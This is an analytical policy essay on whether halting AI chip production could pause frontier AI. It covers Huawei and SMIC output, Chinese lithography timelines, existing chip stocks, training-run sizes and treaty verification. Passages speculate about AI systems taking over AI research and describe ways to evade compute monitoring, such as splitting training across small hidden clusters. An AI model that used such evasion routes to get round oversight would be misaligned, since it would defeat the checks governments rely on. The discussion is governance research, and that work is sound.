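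SMIC also has plenty of wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, each wafer yields about 50 good dies, enough for 25 two-die processors. Huawei could then get 1.5 million processors from 60,000 wafers, which is one month of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. If the yield were a third of that, it would take three months.

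### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 processors will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million much faster processors, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The mix of chips shows how short Huawei is of memory. The last column of this table is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip's speed.

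| Processor | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the processors have no HBM. The 950PR can move only 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, which requires a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiled HBM this year.

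After that, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. Analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could use Chinese HBM to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, allowing for poor yields and for rival Chinese chip designers who want the same memory. Nvidia would make about a hundred times as many.

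The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, saying that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That roughly fits Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, which together provide about one two-hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia's. It doesn't fit Huawei's 2026 total of 880,000, since a hundred times that is 88 million, which is more than half of Nvidia's output.

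Huawei could also smuggle more memory. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI finds this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. By 2030, Huawei might not need smuggled memory to make that many. In an optimistic case where China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but more than all the Nvidia chips in use at the start of this year.

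By then, the weakness of each processor will matter more than the shortage of memory. Nvidia's best processor is already nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times next year. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser than N+3. Huawei therefore plans to stack one layer of transistors on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Both layers have to work, so their yields multiply. In the example above, about half of stacked pairs of phone dies would work ($0.7^2$), but only about 1.5% of stacked pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would ($0.12^2$). Huawei is starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked AI processor until 2030.

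### Shares of the world's AI computing power

By the end of 2025, the main designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's chips accounted for 67% of that computing power (11.4 million H100-equivalents), Google's for 18% (3.1 million), and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei together for about 15% (2.6 million). Stanford HAI calls Huawei's share small but growing, without giving a figure.

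The last quarter in this count looks incomplete. The total rises by only 0.5 million, after a rise of 3.9 million in the quarter before. Voronoi's *Ranked* has much higher shipments for the same three months:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, last quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

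TSMC makes the main AI processors of the first four companies, so its customers supplied about 97% of this computing power. Huawei supplied the other 3%, and some of its chips also contained TSMC dies. Neither count includes smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but including them wouldn't change the shares much.

### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026, The Straits Times identified Shanghai Aishengna as the company behind China's first serial production of immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The state-owned company was founded in 2023 and has taken in teams from two older lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares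 the five with ASML's 130.

Five machines could still make a lot of AI chips if they worked as well as ASML's. At the rates assumed earlier for an ASML machine in a Chinese fab, each could print the finest layers of 260,000 large processors a year, or 1.3 million in total.

But the Chinese machines aren't nearly that good yet. The Straits Times' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Yuliangsheng's prototype, which SMIC was testing in 2025, was for 28 nm chips. A fab might make finer patterns with such a machine by using repeated exposures, but only if the machine placed each exposure very accurately on top of the last, which engineers call overlay. In N+3 the gap between the closest wires is roughly 16 nanometres. An overlay error of 2 nanometres would take up an eighth of that gap, and an error of 6 nanometres, about what a good machine of 2007 might make,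 would take up more than a third.

Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use Chinese lithography machines. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any of these machines since. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC's tests suggest this is changing. The number of wafers SMIC runs through the new machines will be a better measure of their quality than the number of machines Aishengna builds.

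### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had finished a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. They built it with parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by December 2025. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from ASML machines while a camera films each desk.

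A separate company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that its power is just over 15 watts and that Chinese companies make 90% of its components. The company expects to commercialise it in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

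ASML's current sources produce around 500 watts or more. A weaker source has to shine on each part of the wafer for longer, so with a thirtieth of the light, a machine that now exposes 220 wafers an hour would process perhaps ten. ASML took about six years to get from 15 watts to a commercially useful level. Its sources produced about 10 watts in 2011 and reached 250 in 2017.

Optics are an even bigger problem, and Reuters' sources gave them as the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind. Small losses add up over the light's eleven reflections. If each mirror reflected 65% of the light rather than 70%, less than half as much would arrive:

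$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.70}\right)^{11} \approx 0.44$$

The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth and keep their shape as they warm up, or the pattern blurs and shifts. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror.

The machine then has to keep running. Its laser must hit more than 4 billion droplets of tin a day, and the first mirror has to stay clean. A prototype can stop for a week while its builders clean the mirror, but in a fab, wafers would pile up during the wait, and each repair could slightly change the machine's alignment.

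A light source can't print anything without a scanner, masks and photoresist, and Tom's Hardware points out that Langdao Silex has built only the light source. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean specialists doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho thinks Chinese announcements may be meant to persuade the US that its controls are pointless, and Kim Hyung-joon says that state-funded projects need to show results. Both are plausible explanations for the announcements, but neither applies to the Shenzhen prototype, which the Chinese government tried to hide.

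### When China might have its own machines

The most detailed public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026. It assumes that China will need about as long as ASML and the rest of the industry took to develop the same technology.

One way to estimate when China could make 7 nm chips with its own lithography machines is to assume it will take as long as the rest of the industry did. The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese lithography company SMEE opened, gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machines that ASML and SMEE sold gives 2038.

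The other method matches China's prototypes to older ASML machines and assumes China will progress at the same pace. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles an ASML machine from 2007. ASML had a machine suitable for 7 nm chips eight years later, and TSMC used such machines in mass production after eleven, so China would reach these stages in 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the AI Futures Project matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, so China would do the same between 2037 and 2039. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China further back, which would mean the early 2040s.

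| Forecast or goal | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production between 2037 and 2044 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | No date reported | Working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | No date reported | Working chips by 2030 |
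| Specialists quoted by Jo | No date given | No viable machine within ten years |

These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because some are about a first working chip and others are about mass production. China could make a working chip in 2030, as the people in Shenzhen hope, and still be years from making them in quantity. ASML's own EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019.

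A forecast based almost entirely on ASML's history could easily be wrong. China knows which approach worked, so it doesn't have to repeat ASML's experiments with using xenon instead of tin to produce EUV light. It can also hire ASML's former engineers, steal designs and take apart the machines it owns, and its government will pay for years of losses. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already world leaders, and on TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist China uses for DUV, the older technology, so a finished Chinese EUV machine might still need Japanese chemicals.

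Some foreign technologies have been harder to copy than others. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the US, with help from spies, but China has spent decades trying to match Western jet engines despite having plenty of foreign engines to study. Lithography seems closer to jet engines, because the machine has to work all day for years, while a bomb only has to work once.

AI could speed up China's development of EUV machines. The AI Futures Project notes that these machines need millions of lines of code, and that better simulations and automated laboratories could reduce the number of experiments or speed them up. But engineers would still have to polish mirrors and run wafers. Suppose ten years of work remain, four of them software, design and simulation. If AI made that part ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and EUV would arrive in 2033 instead of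 about 2037. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other six years would remain, so AI would have to speed up the physical work as well for China to reach large-scale production by 2030. A pause on training new models wouldn't remove this help, because Chinese engineers could keep using existing models.

Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips in quantity therefore seem more likely to arrive in the mid-2030s than in 2030, and Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. The main uncertainty is how much earlier they could arrive, because nobody knows how much AI will help China develop them.

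### If foreign companies stopped servicing the machines

SMIC's advanced production still depends on machines from ASML. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese companies "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV machines that export rules bar only certain Chinese chipmakers from buying.

If each machine processes 60 wafers a day, as assumed earlier, SMIC needs about 33 machines to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month. If the loss of foreign engineers and parts cut running time by a third, SMIC would lose the output of about 11 machines. Aishengna plans to have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027. If they ran at half the speed of ASML's, they would replace about 12 ASML machines. They probably couldn't print the finest layers, but SMIC could use them for coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones.

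Losing service would also reduce SMIC's output of phone chips before its output of AI chips. Huawei's AI processors need perhaps one month of SMIC's advanced capacity a year. If a service ban halved the number of good dies, they would need two months, and the Chinese government could tell SMIC to make fewer phone chips. CXMT has no such slack, because the supply of HBM already limits how many AI processors Huawei can make. CXMT also uses imported lithography machines, so ending service there would probably reduce the supply of AI chips much more than ending it at SMIC.

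### Enough chips for one training run

China won't match TSMC this decade unless something very surprising happens. But comparisons with TSMC and Nvidia are based on both companies continuing to supply AI chips. If TSMC stopped making AI chips for everyone, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents a year could be the largest supply in the world.

The largest training runs of 2025 each took about 14 million H100-days, assuming the chips reached 40% of their rated speed. If Huawei's chips reach only 20% because its software is less mature than Nvidia's, the same run would take about 28.6 million H100-equivalent days. This table shows how long the chips produced in one year would take to complete that run and one ten times larger.

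| Chips | H100-equivalents | Largest run of 2025 | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2026 with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 8 months | 6.5 years |
| Made in 2026 with any HBM | 500,000 | 2 months | 19 months |
| Made in 2028 with Chinese HBM | 1 million | 1 month | 9 months |
| Made in 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | About 2 days | 16 to 24 days |

So China can already make enough chips to repeat a 2025 frontier training run, even with only its own HBM. But people use 2025's models every day without disaster, so a run ten times larger is probably a better test. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate one of that size would come around the start of 2027. With only Chinese HBM, China couldn't complete it in a reasonable time on its 2026 chips, but by about 2029 it could with chips made in 2028.

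These calculations are theoretical. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued in 2025 that many developers shared the supply of Chinese chips and that defects were common, which made frontier training much harder but not impossible. Huawei itself has had more success, and in 2025 it reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% of their rated speed. Running a hundred times as many together is far harder, because one failed chip can interrupt the whole run.

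Huawei's newest systems may help with this. The company plans to ship one this quarter that links 8,192 processors, though Epoch AI warns that distant processors in it must share connections, so performance will depend heavily on the software. A government that considered the run important enough could also solve the problem of scattered ownership by taking chips from many companies and putting them in one place.

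Chinese production therefore matters much more to a halt than its 3% share suggests. If SMIC and CXMT kept working while TSMC stopped, China would have a small but growing supply of its own chips, and the memory shortage that now limits its output could ease well before China has an EUV machine. A joint halt would have to cover Chinese processors and HBM from the start.

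## How soon a production stop would limit training, and for how long

If every advanced fab closed tomorrow, including China's, AI companies could still train their next models on the chips they already own. A production stop would limit training only gradually, as companies ran out of spare chips and old ones failed. Meanwhile, better training methods would let each remaining chip do more.

### The chips already in use

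By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because it can take months to put a chip into use after it is sold. If the delay is three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and if it is six months, about 12 million.

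Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts more recent growth at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, 20 million would become 52 million by the end of 2026.

Adding up each year's new chips gives another estimate of the total. The stock tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate suggests additions of 33 million in 2026 and a total of 53 million. The two estimates agree so well partly because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

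The news report *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher world total of 44 million H100-equivalents in July, compared with about 34 million at a growth rate of 2.6. It gives the capacity of more than 60 very large data centres as 12 million, about 27% of the world's total. The 12 million includes sites still under construction, which probably explains much of the difference.

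Nobody knows exactly how long these chips will last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory interrupted the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 8% of its chips a year, but some of the faulty chips were presumably repairable.

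So 10% a year is a reasonable guess, perhaps a little high. With no new chips, the share left after five years is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

A stock of 52 million would fall to 31 million. It would reach 20 million, the number that companies had bought by the end of 2025, after nine years, or after a little over four if 20% failed each year. Companies usually retire old chips because new ones do the same work with less electricity. After a production stop there would be no new chips to replace them with, so companies would probably keep the old ones until the chips broke.

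### From an order to its effect

A ban on new ASML machines would take the longest to work, because AI processors need only a small part of the EUV capacity that chipmakers already have. Suppose all the AI chips sold in 2026, about 32 million H100-equivalents, were Nvidia B200s. Each B200 has two dies and counts as 2.3 H100s, so they would need about 28 million good dies, or 560,000 wafers at 50 good dies per wafer. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures and each machine makes 1,000 exposures a day, 23 of the roughly 300 EUV machines ASML has sold could print them all in a year.

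Newer processes use EUV for more layers, but even 50 machines would be only a sixth of the total, so chipmakers could move machines from phone processors to AI processors. If AI chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need all 300 machines in a little under three years. Phone and memory makers would compete for the machines long before that, so a ban might begin to slow AI chip production after a year or two. But existing fabs would keep running unless ASML also stopped servicing their machines.

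Closing the fabs would work faster, but they would still have up to six months of unfinished wafers. At 2026's average production rate, these would become about 16 million more H100-equivalents. Server makers and data centres would then need time to install the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, although by late 2025 it took only weeks. The number of chips in use might therefore keep rising for six to nine months after the fabs started their last wafers. Governments could shorten this period by ordering the fabs to scrap unfinished wafers.

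Only controls on chips already installed could limit training immediately. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. All five are American companies, so the US government could restrict the use of most of the world's AI chips by issuing orders to them.

| What governments stop | What continues | When the stock in use stops growing |
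|---|---|---|
| Sales of ASML machines | Production at existing fabs | Not for years |
| Production of AI chips | Use of every chip already made | After six to nine months |
| Use of installed chips for training | Training on chips that governments can't find | At once, as far as owners obey |

### When training runs would stop growing

The largest training runs could keep growing for some time after production stopped, because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest was used to select posts and adverts for social media users or to serve cloud customers.

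OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the total stock of AI computing power. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year. If both companies did so after a production stop, their share of the fixed stock could rise from 20% to 80% in a year, provided they could outbid everyone else.

The stock of chips also limits the size of a single run. Suppose about 60 million H100-equivalents are running a year after the stop, and one developer uses a tenth of them for 100 days. That run would use 600 million chip-days, about 43 times the 14 million used by one of the largest runs of 2025. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach this size around the end of 2027. If the developer could get half of the world's chips, runs would reach the limit about a year later.

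Competition for chips would probably slow developers before then. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. With no new chips, a company that wanted a larger training run would have to turn away more paying customers. But it could still train new models as large as its last ones, with better methods each time.

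### How many chips a training run needs

A limit on chips works only while dangerous models need a lot of them. The number of chips for a run is

$$N = \frac{C}{u\,P\,t}$$

where $C$ is the run's total FLOP, $P$ is a chip's peak speed, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second. At 40% of that, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the most that a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would allow, takes

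$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.4 \times 989\times10^{12} \times 2.59\times10^{6}} \approx 975\ \text{chips}$$

for 30 days. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 97,500.

The 40% assumption is realistic, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers, for which these chips are rated at twice the speed, but its published figures imply only about 35% of the 989 trillion. The 30-day assumption affects the number of chips more, because a group willing to train for a year could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP with about 80 chips.

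Better methods also reduce $C$. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 975 to 36 after three years ($975/3^3$), few enough to fit in five servers. The drop could be much faster, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold.

Suppose training a dangerous model would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP with today's methods, ten times as much as the largest runs of 2025. This table shows how long it would be before a cluster of each size could train that model within a year of training time.

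| Cluster | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 1.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| One H100 | 12 years | 5.6 years | 3.2 years |

A halt that kept everyone below 1,000 chips might work for anywhere from eighteen months to more than five years. The highest rate of progress seems unlikely to continue through a halt, because some of it may come from copying stronger models, and nobody would be training new ones. Even so, the number of chips that training takes today is a poor basis for planning a twenty-year pause.

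### Does research on better methods need many chips?

If researchers could find better methods only with huge clusters, limiting chips would slow this progress too. The evidence is mixed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s provides.

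However, a method that works in a small test may fail in a large model. Scher cites both industry researchers who say this happens often and a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues found that several of the most important innovations bring different gains at different scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over older designs in larger models. A group with one server might invent another such method without finding out how good it is.

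Economists have tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from data on leading AI companies, depending on whether they assumed that experiments must grow as the largest models do. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how much computing power limits frontier research.

A production stop would do little to limit training, because companies would keep their existing large clusters. With 1.7 million H100s, OpenAI could in theory do more than 1,700 test runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP every month. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, and they can run on existing chips too.

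That is why Scher wants governments to restrict the research itself. If frontier AI research became a crime, Scher expects research effort to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Progress might fall less, since the people who continued could start with the most promising ideas.

### Training across many sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, often every few seconds. In a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then all the sites average their changes and continue from the result.

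This greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Suppose the changes to a model take up 200 gigabytes and the sites have a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Sending the changes then takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sending them after every step would make training take 17 times as long, but sending them every 500 steps would add about 3% to the training time.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run used about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 as much as the largest runs of 2025. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements.

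Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that clusters of around 5,000 chips could share a large training run. Twenty such clusters could complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in about a month, even if splitting the run wasted a few percent of their time. Each cluster's chips would draw up to 3.5 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than the 70 megawatts drawn by 100,000 chips at a single site.

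Distributed training would let companies use more chips in one run than a single site holds, but it wouldn't directly weaken a production stop because it doesn't add any chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for one data centre was about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would now be about 1.7 million, so a company that wanted to use 6 million chips for one run would have to link several sites.

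### Improving a model after its first training

Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict huge amounts of text. They then improve it in other ways, such as having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. These later improvements can take a small fraction of the computing power used for pretraining. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming, with about 5% of the chip-hours it had spent on V3.

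Anyone can download V3, so another group could have done the same with about 500 chips in 12 days. A limit on new training runs would not cover such a group unless it also included the computing power used to train V3. A production stop would not prevent this, since 500 chips are easy to find.

A model can also do better if it works on a problem for longer, but this takes chips every time someone uses the model. Barnett thinks that if this made models dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models. If running a model this way took very many chips, though, it might be possible only in big data centres that inspectors already watched.

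Existing chips can also do more of this work than their rated speeds suggest. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. A production stop would end those hardware improvements, but developers could still improve their software.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

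Belrose's warning that capability could leap forward after a pause is known as the compute overhang objection. An overhang is computing power that developers have but aren't using to train larger models. If governments paused training while fabs kept making chips, companies would probably keep buying them to serve their customers. When the pause ended, they could use those chips for far larger training runs than before, and safety researchers would have little time to study models of intermediate capability.

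Halting chip production answers the hardware part of this objection well, because it stops the spare capacity from building up, but it doesn't address better methods. The table compares what developers could do after a three-year pause with what they can do now. It assumes the chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year or shrinks by 10%, and methods improve threefold a year. The last row uses Scher's upper figure of 10% for the remaining research and assumes progress slows in proportion.

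| During the pause | Chips | Methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only frontier training stops | 18 times | 27 times | 475 times |
| Chip production stops too | 0.73 times | 27 times | 20 times |
| Most research on methods stops too | 0.73 times | 1.4 times | About the same as now |

A production stop would shrink the jump from 475-fold to 20-fold. Both jumps might be smaller, because methods could improve more slowly without frontier training runs to test them on. Three years without a pause would have brought a larger but more gradual increase of more than 3,000-fold (125-fold from larger runs multiplied by 27-fold from better methods). The overhang objection is therefore about how suddenly progress would come, and it doesn't show that a pause would bring dangerous models sooner.

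If AI systems took over AI research, they would need chips to run on, so a large stock of spare chips would make the resulting speed-up worse. Some supporters of a pause think this overhang hardly matters, because such systems would speed up progress far more than spare chips could, and they may be right about that comparison.

Production wouldn't recover immediately either. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers almost stopped building battleships for well over a decade. When Britain started again in 1937, it had lost so many makers of heavy guns and armour that it ordered some armour plate from Czechoslovakia. TSMC would keep more of its skills if governments banned only AI chips and let it go on making phone chips.

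### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

Barnett's paper examines whether governments could still stop if they became convinced of the danger. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, but the question matters just as much to people who only want to keep the option open.

Barnett describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose it and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

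| Kind of problem | Examples | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | Too many unrecorded chips, or new chipmakers in many countries | Mostly difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | Better methods and distributed training | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Dangerous models exist | A company trains one, or releases it | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI, powerful companies, or countries that refuse inspections | Difficult or reversible |

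These problems make one another worse. As methods improve, smaller clusters become dangerous, so governments have to track more of them. This gives a country that already dislikes inspections more reason to refuse them. Smuggled chips are a particular concern because they leave few records investigators could use to find them.

Barnett thinks the biggest change would come when someone trained a dangerous model. Because a few chips can run a copy, governments would then have to watch small clusters all over the world. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this, because the developer could have kept a copy and nobody knows how to prove otherwise. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

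Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a model capable of great harm, even if it could do no great harm itself. By that definition, the most important moment might pass without an accident or any other obvious warning. A company could train a model that was very good at AI research, which could then use chips the company already had to find better training methods.

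There is no clear point of no return, so Barnett wants governments to act early. But this argument applies equally well in any year, and would have supported the same measures in 2020. Barnett partly avoids this problem by recommending measures that cost much less than a halt. Governments would keep records of existing chips, stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips. They would also develop ways to monitor chips and require AI companies to report new capabilities.

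The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, though the oil and tobacco industries delayed regulation for decades. But the ratings show how little a production stop would do on its own. It would make chips, old and new, easier to track. But the five problems that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern better methods or dangerous models, and companies could cause any of them with the chips they already have.

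## Whether a joint halt could be verified and agreed

If China signed a halt, the main worry would be cheating rather than open competition. Tens of millions of AI chips would still be in use, so the US and China would each have to check the other's data centres as well as its fabs. Two research groups have published detailed plans for this. One plan would ban large training runs, perhaps for decades, while the other would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision.

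### A treaty against large training runs

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

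Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The treaty would set a separate limit on further training of existing models, because improving a finished model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Turning V3 into R1 takes about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, twice that limit.

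Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, share fast connections or work together on a task. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would pass the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP. So someone with a small private cluster could break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

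The treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. Monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list, and an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which is few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to be useful.

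Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues consider wide membership essential because they expect a deal between the US and China alone would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

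An executive council, at first just the US and China, would run the treaty by consensus and approve challenge inspections, which are visits to undeclared sites or sites that another country suspects. On this wording, either government could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. However, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

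The treaty would leave most chips running. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that withdrew could therefore resume training quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had scrapped the chips and fabs, as Krueger wants. They would keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI, which they hope would make the treaty easier to accept.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A, and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work:

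1. The two governments tell chip designers and fabs to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they do.
2. They look for existing chips, using customer records and the visible size of large data centres. The project expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

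Plan A uses the chokepoints in chip production to track chips, while the fabs would keep making more. One participant who liked the plan, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, preferred a version that heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets research on methods continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project also includes a much longer halt, Plan S, as an option, and says it might be better than Plan A.

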